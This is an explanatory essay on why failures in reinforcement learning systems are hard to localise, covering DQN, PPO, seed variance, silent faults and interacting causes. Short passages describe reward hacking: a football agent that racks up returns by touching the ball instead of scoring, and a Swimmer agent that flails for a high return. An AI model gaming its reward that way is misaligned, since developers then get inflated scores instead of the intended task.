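# Why failures in reinforcement learning systems are hard to localise

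## The parts of a reinforcement learning system and what can go wrong in each

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent tries actions in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot, receives a number after each action, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that brings a higher total. Developers use the method to train game players, robot controllers and, more recently, language models. The trained agents often perform poorly. An agent may stop improving after an hour, drive in circles, or pile up points without ever finishing the level. To fix it, a developer needs to know which part of the system to change, but can seldom tell from the agent's behaviour alone, because all the parts shape that behaviour together.

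### Once round the loop

The environment is always in some state, which for a robot arm might be the angle and speed of every joint, plus the position of a cup on the table. The agent usually receives only part of this information, in an observation, which is a list of numbers that a piece of code computes from the state. The mapping from state to numbers is called the observation encoding. The agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, assigns a probability to each available action, and the agent samples an action from these probabilities. The environment then moves to a new state. A second piece of code, the reward function, returns a number $r_t$ for the step, and the training algorithm uses the record of observations, actions and rewards to adjust the policy. This loop often repeats for millions of steps.

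An agent's observation may not reveal the whole state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in a maze that receives only the view ahead. The same view of a door can come from many different places, each of which calls for a different action. Textbook formulas often assume that the observation does reveal the whole state (a "Markov decision process"). The formulas below do too, and use $s$ for whatever the agent receives.

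Training aims at a sum of rewards. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and the return from step $t$ of an episode is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as Murphy works out, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away counts for $0.99^{15} = 0.86$, and one that lies 17 steps away for 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts.

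The value function is the return one can expect on average from a state under a given policy, and the Q-function is the same thing for a state and a first action:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s, a]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over episodes played with policy $\pi$, and the bar means "given": the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and, for $Q$, takes action $a$ there.

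The difference $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$ is the advantage of the action: how much better it is than what the policy does on average.

Murphy's smallest example is a column of three cells with an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down; the bottom exit pays 1 and everything else pays 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal Q-values for moving down are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 from the top cell to the bottom one, and moving up is worth less in every cell. In the middle cell, both moves are worth 0 if $\gamma = 0$, and both are worth 1 if $\gamma = 1$, because an agent that moves up can come back and collect the same reward later. So even though the cells and rewards haven't changed, an agent in the middle cell has no reason to head for the goal when $\gamma$ is 0 or 1.

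### What the designer chooses

A simulator by itself poses no learning problem. It has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a rule $T$ for how actions change states, and a distribution of starting states. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, write what the designer adds as a pair $(\phi, R)$:

$$\phi: \mathcal{S} \to \mathcal{O}, \qquad R: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{S} \to \mathbb{R}$$

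The observation encoding $\phi$ and the reward function $R$ combine with the simulator to define the problem the agent faces. $\phi$ turns each simulator state into an observation, and $R$ gives a reward after each step. Two teams with the same physics engine and the same robot can therefore be training on quite different problems, only one of which is learnable.

Jaswal and colleagues kept the training algorithm, the networks and the settings fixed, and had a language model write and revise programs for $\phi$, for $R$, or for both. In a grid world where the agent had to place one object next to another, revising only the reward function led to 19% success, compared with 99% when the search could change both. For a robot arm that had to follow a moving point, revising only the observations led to 0% success, revising only the reward led to 70%, and changing both led to 45%. Each figure is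 an average over ten training runs that differ only in their random numbers. The programs came from a single search per task, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the wide gaps between them. Those gaps suggest that the main problem was the observations in the grid world and the reward in the robot arm task.

### How the agent learns

One way to learn a value is to play an episode to its end and add up the rewards. Most algorithms take a shortcut. After each step they move the estimate for the current state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

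$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. This is bootstrapping: the algorithm learns a value from its own later estimate. In the column of three cells, with all estimates at 0 and $\eta = 1$, Murphy's first episode ends at the bottom exit and sets the value of moving down from the lowest cell to 1. The second episode carries 0.9 to the middle cell, and the third carries 0.81 to the top.

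Errors travel by the same route. Nothing follows an exit, so the correct target there is the reward alone. The code therefore needs a flag that switches off the second term at the end of an episode. Suppose a programmer forgets the flag, and the network outputs 0.5 for both exits. The lowest cell then gets $1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1.45$, the middle cell 1.31 and the top cell 1.17. The program raises no error, and in this tiny world the agent still walks the right way, since moving down still has the higher value in each cell. A developer who looked only at the top cell would find an inflated number two cells away from the mistake.

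DQN, short for deep Q-network, applies this idea to a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a Q-value for every action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) combined it with a replay memory, a store of past steps from which the program draws random batches for training. To explore, the agent acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes the usual schedule, which lowers $\varepsilon$ from 1 to a small value such as 0.05. Training reduces the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Because the target depends on the network's own Q-values, it shifts whenever the network changes, which can make training unstable. Later versions of DQN therefore compute the target with an older copy of the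 network, called the target network, which they update only periodically.

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, adjusts the policy directly. In the version of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the agent collects a batch of steps with its current policy, estimates the advantage $\hat{A}$ of each action with the help of a learned value function (so bootstrapping comes in here as well), and then makes several passes over the batch to make good actions more likely. To keep the policy from lurching, the algorithm maximises the average over the batch of

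$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 0.8, 1.2)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. If the old policy chose a good action with probability 0.10, the objective stops improving once the new probability passes 0.12. Schulman and colleagues tested what the clipping contributes on seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. With clipping the average was 0.82; without it, or any other brake, −0.39. A single task, on which the unclipped version ended far below random play, pulled that average under zero, but a developer who left out the clipping on that task would see a disastrous agent and have no obvious reason to suspect one missing operation.

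A supervised model, such as an image classifier, trains on inputs paired with correct answers. The training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce a measured gap between its outputs and those answers. The model's outputs don't affect which examples come next.

### Reward, return and success

People casually use "reward" to mean three quantities, which can diverge. The first is the coded reward, which the training algorithm uses at each step. The second is the logged return, which a developer watches as a learning curve. The third is success at the task, which the other two may not reflect.

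In DQN on Atari games, the coded reward differs from the game score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes clipping every reward to the range from −1 to 1. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), clipping is meant to let one learning rate work across many games, but it introduces a bias. Suppose one agent hits ten targets worth 10 points each, and another hits two targets worth 200 points each. The first scores 100 in the game and collects a clipped return of 10, while the second scores 400 and collects 2. Leaving discounting aside, training favours the first agent although the second has the higher score, and their ranking on the learning curve depends on whether the programmer logs rewards before or after clipping. Discounting creates a smaller gap between the training objective and the reported score. Schulman and colleagues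 discount future rewards during training but grade each run by its undiscounted total reward over the last 100 episodes.

The return can also rise while success falls. Murphy mentions a football agent that gets a small extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Suppose a touch earns a reward of 0.1 and a goal earns 1. An episode with one goal and five touches has a return of 1.5, and an episode with no goals and fifty touches has a return of 5, so the learning curve would show a large improvement even though the agent had stopped scoring.

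Jaswal and colleagues therefore measure success over a whole episode, separately from the step-by-step reward that the search has to find. In the robot-arm task, an episode succeeds if the tip of the arm stays within 2 cm of the moving point on average over 500 steps. In another task, a four-legged robot has to withstand random pushes, and an episode succeeds if the robot stays up for all 500 steps and keeps its average displacement under 10 cm.

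### Failure, symptom and fault

A failure occurs when an agent does not do what its designers wanted, regardless of the logged return. The football agent with its fifty touches failed even though its return was a record. A symptom is an observable sign of a failure, such as a flat learning curve, an agent that circles, or a value estimate that grows without limit. A fault is a defect in design or code that contributes to the failure, and localisation means finding which component must change to remove the fault.

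*Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) begins with a DQN agent that a developer on the programming forum Stack Overflow had written for CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The symptom was a low return that had stopped rising, and the underlying fault was missing exploration code, so the agent always took the action with the highest Q-value. The accepted answer added a random action with probability $2^{-n/30}$ in episode $n$, which makes every action random at the start, half of them by episode 30 and about one in a thousand by episode 300. A flat return curve is not enough to identify missing exploration as the fault, because a learning rate that is far too low could also flatten it.

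Even practitioners can confuse symptoms with faults. When Nikanjam and colleagues asked 19 developers and researchers whether their catalogue of faults had left anything out, two replies named effects, such as "diverging behaviour and instability", without giving a cause.

A fault can sit in any of five places, though some failures come from a combination of settings that would each be harmless alone. An example for each place:

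- Reward function: a programmer types a plus sign where a minus belongs, and every collision earns a point.
- Observation encoding: the agent receives a single frame of a ball game, which shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The Atari set-up described above feeds the network the last four frames.
- Environment: every training maze has its exit in the same corner, so the agent learns to go to that corner and fails in a maze with the exit elsewhere.
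- Training algorithm and its code: the program refreshes DQN's target network too often, and learning becomes unstable, a fault that Nikanjam and colleagues list alongside missing exploration.
- Network architecture: the last layer squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1, while the values it should learn run to 5 or −20.

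## Why supervised models are easier to debug

An image classifier can have faults in most of the same places as a reinforcement learning agent, including its data, training code and network. But *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed et al., 2024) argues that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent the policy or the value function, poses diagnostic problems that other deep learning does not. Programmers' forum posts offer some evidence on whether developers find it harder to debug.

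### Evidence from developers' questions

For their catalogue of faults, Nikanjam and colleagues searched Stack Overflow for questions about reinforcement learning in general or about four popular software frameworks for it. They found 2,072, of which 329 (16%) had an accepted answer, meaning one that the asker had marked as correct. They added 432 closed GitHub issues to these 329 questions and reviewed all 761 by hand. They discarded faults in the frameworks themselves, ordinary programming mistakes, and cases whose root cause they could not identify. That left 27 faulty programs, which they sorted into 11 types of fault. Because they excluded cases without a clear cause, the catalogue is biased towards faults that somebody managed to locate.

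The 16% figure understates how many questions got a correct answer. Nikanjam and colleagues read a random sample of 207 of the 1,743 questions without an accepted answer and found that 32% had a correct answer the asker had never marked as accepted. Another 20% were about basic concepts, and 7% were irrelevant. If the sample is representative, about 43% of all the questions got a correct answer.

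Accepted answers to reinforcement learning questions took a median of 13 hours to arrive. Nikanjam and colleagues compare this with a figure of under 5 hours for deep learning questions from *An Empirical Study of Common Challenges in Developing Deep Learning Applications* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019). But the deep learning figure is an average for difficult questions about performance, while the 13 hours is a median for all reinforcement learning questions. The reinforcement learning average was 2.07 days, or about 50 hours, so comparing averages would make the gap much wider, though the questions would still differ in kind. A shortage of experts would also slow answers, and Nikanjam and colleagues name it as a likely reason, along with the complexity of the systems.

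These numbers can't settle the matter, so the case for a real difference has to rest on how the two kinds of training work. It has six premises:

1. An agent's behaviour produces its own training data, so a fault changes the data that would reveal it.
2. The training loss does not track performance.
3. A bad decision and its cost can lie far apart.
4. Results vary so much between seeds that a single run proves little.
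5. Most faults raise no error, and developers have no known correct output to compare with.
6. Each test of a hypothesis costs a training run.

### The agent collects its own data

The CartPole agent whose developer left out exploration is an example. CartPole pays a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. If the untrained network happens to output 0.2 for left and 0.1 for right in every state, the agent pushes left until the pole falls, perhaps after ten steps, and fills its replay memory with pushes to the left. Training then raises the value of left towards the returns in the memory, to about 5, but there is no data to correct the value of right. The agent now favours left more strongly than it did before training. The steps that would expose the mistake, in which it pushes right and the pole stays up longer, never enter the memory.

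A real network's outputs vary from state to state, so a real agent would mix the two actions to some degree, but it would still never try an action it rates lower. The accepted fix halves the chance of a random action every 30 episodes. If all episodes were the same length, training would include about 44 episodes' worth of random actions, half of them pushes to the right.

A developer who opened the replay memory would see that nearly all the actions were the same, but could not tell whether this caused the failure or resulted from it. A reward function that mistakenly favoured the left action would fill the memory in the same way.

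The closest equivalent in supervised learning is a silent data bug, such as a script that drops every photo of a cat, so that the classifier never learns to recognise one. This bug raises no error either, but the classifier doesn't change the photos on the disk, so the developer can count the labels before training and find zero cats. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Deshpande (2020) gives this difference as the main reason why debugging tools for supervised learning suit reinforcement learning badly, because understanding a reinforcement learning algorithm requires understanding how it affects the data it collects.

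Some supervised systems do influence their own data. A bank that trains a credit model only on customers its previous model approved never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid. The model has much the same problem as the CartPole agent, but its effect on the data changes only when the bank retrains it, while the agent's data can change after every update.

### A low loss can accompany a useless agent

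DQN's targets depend on its own Q-values rather than on fixed correct answers, and its loss can be tiny even when the agent is useless. In the earlier column of three cells, only the bottom exit gives a reward. If all estimates start at 0, an agent that always leaves by the top exit receives 0 and predicts 0, so its loss is 0. If a random move later takes it out through the bottom exit, the target is 1 and the prediction is 0, so the squared error rises to 1 even though the agent has just found the reward.

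The loss function can also change during training. Deshpande ranks methods by how often this happens. In REINFORCE, the simplest method that adjusts a policy directly, the loss function stays fixed. In DQN, it changes whenever the program refreshes the target network. In actor-critic methods, where a learned value function guides the policy, it changes at every step. Bouchoucha and colleagues add that an improving agent may reach parts of the environment it has never seen, where its predictions are poor.

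In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Matthew Rahtz describes rebuilding a system in which a neural network, the reward predictor, learns from human feedback which behaviour to reward. The predictor compares two video clips using two identical copies of a network. Rahtz noticed that his code for dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, was switching off different parts in each copy. When he corrected this, the agent stopped learning, although the predictor's accuracy looked exactly the same.

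The loss can also mislead in supervised training. When a classifier overfits, its loss on the training photos keeps falling while it gets worse on new ones. Developers catch this by checking its accuracy on labelled photos kept out of training. The closest equivalent for an agent is to let it act and add up its rewards, which is why developers watch this total, the return, more than the loss.

The return can also be misleading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports that in Swimmer, a simulated task in which a jointed body has to swim forward, an agent can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, while PPO averaged only 107. Because the learning curve of a flailing agent can look like progress, the paper recommends showing videos of the trained agent alongside its returns.

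### The cost of a mistake arrives late

Suppose a delivery robot takes a wrong turn at step 20 of an episode, runs out of battery at step 180, and receives a penalty of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty counts for only $0.99^{160} = 0.20$ at the wrong turn. Bootstrapping updates each state's value from the next state's, so if the program goes through the episode from start to end, the penalty moves back one step per pass and takes about 160 passes to reach the turn. Updating the states in reverse order would be faster, but the algorithm would still have to identify which earlier action caused the shutdown.

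When a classifier gets 50 out of 1,000 test photos wrong, the developer can open those 50 photos and trace each mistake to a single photo. This is harder with a reinforcement learning agent's log. If the agent takes a wrong turn at step 20 and the symptom appears at step 180, any of the 160 actions since the wrong turn might look like the cause.

Supervised models that use their own outputs as inputs are more like reinforcement learning systems. If a weather model predicts Tuesday's temperature from its own forecast for Monday, a bad forecast for Monday can make the rest of the week's forecasts wrong. But the records contain each day's actual temperature, so a developer can find the first day the forecast went wrong. A developer can't do the same with the robot's log, because it doesn't record the correct action at each step.

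The delay matters more in some tasks than in others. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, a fall ends the episode early, so a developer has fewer steps to search. The difficulty disappears if the reward for each action comes immediately and the action has no later effects.

### Luck between runs

A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory moves. Small early differences can grow because they change which data the agent collects next. Supervised training also depends on seeds, but every run learns from the same examples.

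Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' average learning curves as if they came from different algorithms. A standard statistical test showed a clear difference ($t = -9.09$, $p = 0.0016$), although both groups used the same algorithm. The exact p-value deserves some caution, because ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and a few of those will look extreme by chance. Still, a researcher who had changed one line of code between the two groups would probably have attributed the difference to that line. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) used statistical power analysis, which estimates how many runs are needed to detect a difference of a given size.

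*What Broke & Why* (2026) does this for reinforcement learning as a further stage of training for existing models. There, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. To establish a gain of 5 percentage points, a developer needs 16 seeds for each version, for 3 points 44, and for 2 points about 99. These numbers match the usual formula

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

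where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ the gain. It allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain that is real. Because $\delta$ enters as a square, large effects are cheap to confirm. With the same spread, a repair that raises success from 10% to 60% would be obvious after two or three runs. The trouble is with faults that cost a few points each, and with settings where the outcome is all or nothing.

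Rahtz reran the settings that had solved his simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and only one run in three succeeded. If a correct program works on a third of its random seeds, a developer who tries the right fix on three seeds has a 30% chance of seeing every run fail and may reject the fix. Reducing that chance below 5% would take eight runs.

Recent reinforcement learning results still vary widely between random seeds. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks that involve both a reward and a safety cost, with 20 seeds each. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average score to either side of that average. This fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five. With ten, it ranged from about 5% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest. Even a narrow interval from a few seeds could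 be misleading. On two tasks, three runs happened to agree closely, but the next 17 gave different results.

Variation between seeds can lead a developer to blame the wrong component. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward objectives, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, with three seeds each. On a measure of behavioural dependence, the accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The faithfulness runs have the higher average, but a developer who trained only once with each objective would see accuracy score higher in two of the nine possible pairings and tie in a third, and might conclude that the faithfulness reward was at fault.

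Many researchers still don't check how much their results vary between runs. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found that 38 didn't discuss repeated runs and only 22 properly analysed variance. It recommends at least five runs, which is enough to detect a large effect but far too few to detect a 2-point gain.

### Faults without an error message

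In the forum cases, the symptom often gave little indication of the fault. Nikanjam and colleagues list the symptom and the fault for 11 of the real programs they collected. Two produced an error message, and two had unstable learning with a rising loss. For the other seven, the only recorded symptom was bad performance, but the faults were of five types: missing exploration, a badly chosen exploration rate, a failure to detect the end of an episode, a wrong rule for updating values, and a wrong final layer in the network.

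The full catalogue sorts the faults into four groups. Three types of fault concern the exchange with the environment, such as forgetting to reset it between episodes. Two concern exploration, four concern how the networks are updated, and two concern the output layer. To check the catalogue, Nikanjam and colleagues sent a survey to 210 developers and researchers, of whom 19 replied. Of those, 17 (89%) had encountered missing exploration, and 63% rated it as both serious and hard to detect or fix, the highest share for any type. Since the fix in the CartPole program took only a few lines, most of the effort presumably goes into finding the fault. The survey is small, and people who had struggled with debugging may have been more likely to answer it.

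Rahtz's longest search for a fault took a couple of months. His training runs kept failing, and he had many theories about why. The cause was a mistake in normalisation, the rescaling of numbers to a standard range. He had normalised the observations that went to the policy but forgotten those that went to the reward predictor, and the predicted rewards had a normalisation problem as well. Even so, the predictor's accuracy was fine throughout. He got his clue by asking why training worked much better when he fed in the difference between successive frames. Subtracting one frame from the next turned the unchanging background into zeros, which hinted that the size of the raw numbers was the problem.

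Supervised models have silent faults of this kind too. A programmer can forget to normalise test photos, and accuracy drops without any error message. But each photo comes with a label, so the programmer can follow one wrongly classified photo through the program until the numbers look odd. Even imperfect labels can show which of two classifiers is better. If 10% of the labels in a two-class test are flipped at random, a classifier whose true accuracy is $a$ will score $0.1 + 0.8a$ on average. One that is right 95% of the time will then score 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time will score 82%.

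A developer can seldom say what action an agent should have taken in a given state, or what return a correct program would reach. Published implementations may not provide a reliable reference either. Henderson and colleagues compared three public versions of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings, and the average returns over five seeds were 1,939, 834 and 205. A developer whose version reached 800 could therefore judge it successful or broken depending on which of these they compared it with.

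### The price of a test

If a program gives its answer within seconds, a developer can try out every idea. Rahtz's runs took up to 10 hours. Training an agent to play the video game Pong used 16 processor cores for 10 hours, so three seeds took 480 core-hours and cost about $15. Testing five suspected faults with three seeds each would take 150 hours if the runs had to follow one another. Getting his system to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing its first version, and the project took eight months instead of the planned three. He eventually began thinking through the possible causes before starting a run, for several days if necessary, and keeping a detailed log of what each run was meant to find out.

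Faster simulators have since weakened the premise that reinforcement learning experiments are slow. The *CRAX* benchmark runs both the physics simulation and the training on a graphics processor. Tomilin and colleagues completed a PPO run of 500 million steps on a robot-arm task in 13 minutes with a single high-end card. At that speed, ten seeds take a little over two hours, so a developer has time to test unlikely ideas. Training on physical robots can't be sped up this way.

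Large supervised models can also take days to train, but developers can answer many questions about them without retraining. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on the background of a photo can blank out the background and check the output a moment later. The same kind of test on a trained agent shows which action it would choose, but not whether it would have learned to choose differently with another exploration rate.

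### Taking the difficulties away

Contextual bandit problems lie between supervised and reinforcement learning. The agent receives an observation, chooses one action and gets its reward at once, and the choice has no influence on the next observation. Suppose a news site picks one of three headlines for each visitor, and the headlines would attract clicks from 5%, 4% and 8% of visitors. If the programmer forgot to include exploration, the site might show only the first headline. Its prediction of 5% would be accurate and its loss as low as possible, but the log would contain no data on the better third headline.

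The delay is gone, and so is the moving target, because the program learns from actual clicks and not from its own estimates. But the agent still decides which data it gets, and the log doesn't contain the best choice for each visitor. The fault is much easier to expose, though. If the site showed each of 3,000 visitors a headline chosen at random, the three headlines would get about 1,000 visitors each and around 50, 40 and 80 clicks.

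Offline reinforcement learning removes a different difficulty because the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps, which a developer can inspect before training, as with photos in supervised learning. Delayed rewards and bootstrapping remain, and bootstrapping can become more dangerous. Suppose a CartPole dataset contains only pushes to the left, and the network outputs 8 for pushing right. DQN's target uses the highest Q-value in the next state, so with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the target for pushing left becomes $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$, based on an action that never appears in the data. An agent that could collect new data would soon push right and find out whether the 8 was accurate, but with fixed data any error stays and spreads to other states.

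Variation between seeds doesn't disappear either. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) trained offline agents to reach given goals in four simulated environments and reports average variances between seeds of 0.0025 to 0.0043, which it calls small. They are small enough for the paper's broad comparisons, but they correspond to standard deviations of about 0.05 to 0.07. With that much spread, a developer would need about a hundred seeds or more per version to confirm a 2-point gain, according to the calculation in *What Broke & Why*.

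Giving the agent the correct action for every recorded moment turns training into ordinary supervised learning. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) did this with a low-cost robot arm that had to grasp a ball. With 100 demonstrations and a method called Diffusion Policy, the policy trained with one seed succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while the policy trained with another failed all 10, then failed all 10 again in a repeat test. Both policies usually missed the ball at their first grasp. The better one recovered and reached it in 7 of its 10 attempts, the other in only 2 of 20. Neither policy influenced its training data, but each missed grasp left the arm in a new position, and the policy had to continue from there whether or not a demonstration had covered it.

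## Interacting causes: when a failure has no single location

The CartPole agent without exploration had a single fault, which a few lines of code fixed. Other failures come from two settings that are harmful only in combination, or from two faults that would each make the agent fail on their own. In these cases, developers can agree on every fact about the program and still disagree about where the fault is, because they mean different things by its location.

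### Two definitions of a fault's location

Under one definition, a fault is any place where the program differs from its specification, a description of what the program ought to do. PPO's published objective clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, so a program presented as PPO but lacking the clipping has a fault, whether or not the agent performs worse because of it. A developer can find the fault by reading the code, without training anything.

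Checking code against a specification works fairly well for training algorithms, although published descriptions leave gaps. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on PPO and TRPO in which small details of the code changed performance more than the choice of algorithm did. Reward functions and observation encodings seldom have a specification at all. No document specifies how much a touch of the ball is worth to a football agent, or whether a robot arm should receive a cup's coordinates or its distance from the cup. If a designer awards 0.1 per touch and gets an agent that does nothing except touch the ball, the reward function is still the one they meant to write, unlike code in which a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus.

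The other definition asks what would repair the agent. Write the set-up as a list of components $c_1, \dots, c_n$ (reward function, encoding, discount factor and so on), and let $Y$ be the average success of agents trained with it. If the designers require success of at least $Y^*$ and the agent falls short, component $i$ is a location of the failure when some other setting $c_i'$ is enough by itself:

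$$Y(c_1, \dots, c_i', \dots, c_n) \ge Y^*$$

This repair definition applies to every component because it needs only a success metric. Rachum and colleagues plan a benchmark based on the same idea. They would give a programmer a deliberately broken agent and score only how well the repaired agent performs, because they expect any judgement of whether the programmer found the root cause to be subjective. The drawback of the definition is that several components, or none, can satisfy it.

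The two definitions can contradict each other. Rahtz's dropout mistake was a fault by any specification, but his agent learned only while the mistake was there. Putting the mistake back into the corrected program would therefore have counted as a repair.

There is evidence from supervised networks that a fault can often be repaired in more than one way. In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested four tools that try to identify the fault in a badly performing network, such as a wrong learning rate or loss function. They first scored the tools against the known repair for each network. They then searched for other repairs by changing the faulty network, training each variant ten times and continuing from the best ones. They counted any variant at least as accurate as the known repair as another right answer. The best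 average recall, meaning the share of the true faults that a tool identifies, was 0.31 with one right answer per network and 0.61 with the alternatives included. Part of that rise is automatic, since a longer list of right answers is easier to match, but tools that had looked wrong had often identified a change that worked.

A successful repair doesn't prove that anyone has found the fault. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) reports that random search over a network's settings, which involves no diagnosis, often beat the most advanced repair tool from software engineering. A reinforcement learning agent has a reward function, an observation encoding and an environment as well as the settings of a supervised network, so there are probably even more ways to repair it.

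### A corridor with two treasures

A small example shows how different faults can produce the same behaviour. Its rewards and several of its faults come from a grid world that Rachum and colleagues propose as a test environment. An agent stands in a corridor. A treasure with a reward of 1 lies one step to its left, a treasure with a reward of 10 lies six steps to its right, and taking either ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the near treasure is worth 1 and the far one $10 \times 0.99^5 = 9.51$, so the agent should walk right.

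Three faults make it take the near treasure instead:

- Reward function: the program clips every reward to at most 1. The far treasure is now worth $0.99^5 = 0.951$, slightly less than the near one.
- Discount factor: a designer sets it to 0.3. The far treasure is worth $10 \times 0.3^5 = 0.024$.
- Exploration: the untrained network happens to favour left in every cell, and the agent acts at random in only 5% of its steps. Half of those random steps go right, so six steps to the right in a row come up about once in four billion episodes. An agent that acted entirely at random would reach the far treasure in one episode out of seven.

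The observation encoding and the network can cause the same behaviour, but only if the layout changes between episodes. In a fixed corridor, the agent can learn that walking right earns more, even if it cannot identify the object at the far end. Suppose instead that the far cell holds the treasure of 10 in one episode out of twenty and a worthless stone in the rest, and that every episode ends after six steps, which leaves no time to turn back. The agent should now walk right only when the treasure is there. If the encoding uses the same number for treasures and stones, walking right is worth $0.05 \times 9.51 = 0.48$ on average, so the agent does better to take the reward of 1 every time. The same happens if the network receives the whole corridor but computes its output only from cells within two steps of the agent, because its output at the moment of choice is then the same whether the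 far cell holds the treasure or a stone.

In all five cases, a developer watching the agent sees it step left and collect 1, and the learning curve settles at 1.

The repair definition doesn't always identify the setting that somebody got wrong. Raising the discount from 0.3 to 0.99 repairs the agent, but so does raising the far treasure to 412, since $412 \times 0.3^5$ is just over 1, the value of the near treasure. A developer who suspects the reward function would try larger rewards, see the agent walk right, and conclude that the suspicion was right. If rewards are clipped, however, changing the discount can't repair the agent. Both treasures then pay 1, so the far one is worth $\gamma^5$, which is below 1 for every discount factor below 1.

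### Two harmless changes that fail together

Go back to the fixed corridor and consider two milder changes, a discount factor of 0.9 and a far treasure of 1.5. The cells give the value of the far treasure and the agent's choice:

| | Far treasure pays 10 | Far treasure pays 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99 | 9.51, walks right | 1.43, walks right |
| Discount 0.9 | 5.90, walks right | 0.89, takes the near one |

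Neither change alone affects the agent's behaviour, but the two together make the agent fail. A specification does not help locate the fault, because reinforcement learning theory allows both a discount of 0.9 and a treasure of 1.5. Under the repair definition, the failure has two locations, because restoring either setting fixes it.

Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with a quantity called the interaction. Take two components, A and B, each with an original setting (0) and a changed one (1), and let $Y_{10}$ be the performance with A changed and B left alone. Changing A has the effect $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$ when B is in its original setting and $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$ when B has changed too. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

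$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

If $I$ is zero, the effects are additive, and a developer can study each component separately. In the corridor, an agent scores 1 if it walks right and 0 if it doesn't. Then $I = 0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$, the lowest value possible when neither change does harm alone.

The result depends on what $Y$ measures. If $Y$ is the value of the far treasure instead of success, the same formula gives about +3.1. If $Y$ is the logarithm of that value, the formula gives exactly 0, because each change multiplies the value by a fixed factor (0.62 for the lower discount and 0.15 for the smaller treasure). The interaction in behaviour arises because the agent's choice switches abruptly once the far treasure is worth less than 1. A developer who recorded only the agent's choice would see three successes and a sudden failure, while one who also recorded its value estimates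 would see the margin shrink well before the behaviour changed.

Rachum and colleagues list the cut from 10 to 1.5 as a malfunction by itself, because they expect it to make an agent camp on the small treasures of their grid. In the corridor, the first treasure ends the episode, so the agent cannot camp, and the same cut is harmless unless someone also lowers the discount factor.

### Masking

A setting of one component masks a fault in another if the fault doesn't affect the agent's performance under that setting but would under a different one. In the corridor, the treasure of 10 masks the low discount of 0.9, which a team could use for a year without trouble. If a colleague then rebalanced the rewards and the agent began to fail, the team would probably blame the colleague, whose change came last.

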